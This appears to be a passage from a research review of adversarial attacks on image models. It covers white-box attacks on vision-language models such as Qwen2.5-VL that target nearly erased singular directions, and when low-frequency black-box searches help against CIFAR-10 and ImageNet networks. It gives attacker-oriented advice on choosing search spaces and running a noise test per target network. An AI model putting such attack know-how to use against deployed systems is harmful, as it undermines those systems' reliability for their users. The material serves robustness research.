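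The researchers attacked Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 on 100 ImageNet images, with maximum-norm budgets of 0.002 to 0.005 and full access to the weights. An existing attack that only makes the model's internal representations differ from those of the clean image also moved them towards the bottom ten singular vectors in some of the fully connected layers, but not in the attention layers. This probably puts information about the image where the next layer almost discards it.

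They then built an attack that targets these directions. On Qwen2.5-VL, it reduced the word overlap between the clean and attacked answers by 31% to 98% more than the strongest alternative did. On Gemma 3, the advantage was at most 3%. They say the effect on Qwen2.5-VL is large because that model has the highest proportion of nearly erased directions. Their counts don't quite support this, because 27.7% of the layers they examined in LLaVA-1.5 have a singular value below 0.001, compared with 24.9% in Qwen2.5-VL.

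These singular vectors are the same for every image, but they are directions in a hidden layer, and the pixel changes that move the representation towards them can differ from image to image. A query attacker can't compute those changes without the weights. The results support the idea that a few internal directions matter, but they don't show that a small, fixed set of image perturbations would be enough.

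### Where a low-frequency restriction should fail

These tests don't rule out any of the three causes. The data have the strongest experimental support, because reversing the frequencies in the images reversed the sensitivities of otherwise identical networks. Pooling, kernel size and patch size change how readily a network uses each frequency, and adversarial training shifts the remaining sensitivity towards low frequencies.

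An attacker should therefore expect little or no benefit from searching only low frequencies against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and SimBA's results on CIFAR-10 fit this. The same should be true of any task in which fine detail separates the classes, and of networks trained specifically to resist low-frequency perturbations. CLIP encoders are a borderline case.

Restricting the search to low frequencies should work best against ImageNet networks with adversarial training, although fooling these networks also takes larger perturbations. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that their results explain why low-frequency attacks need fewer queries. This explanation is convincing for ImageNet, but their CIFAR-10 results imply that it depends on the dataset.

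An attacker who is unsure can run Guo and colleagues' noise test on the target network. The test uses queries, but the attacker needs to run it only once per network, even to attack many images.
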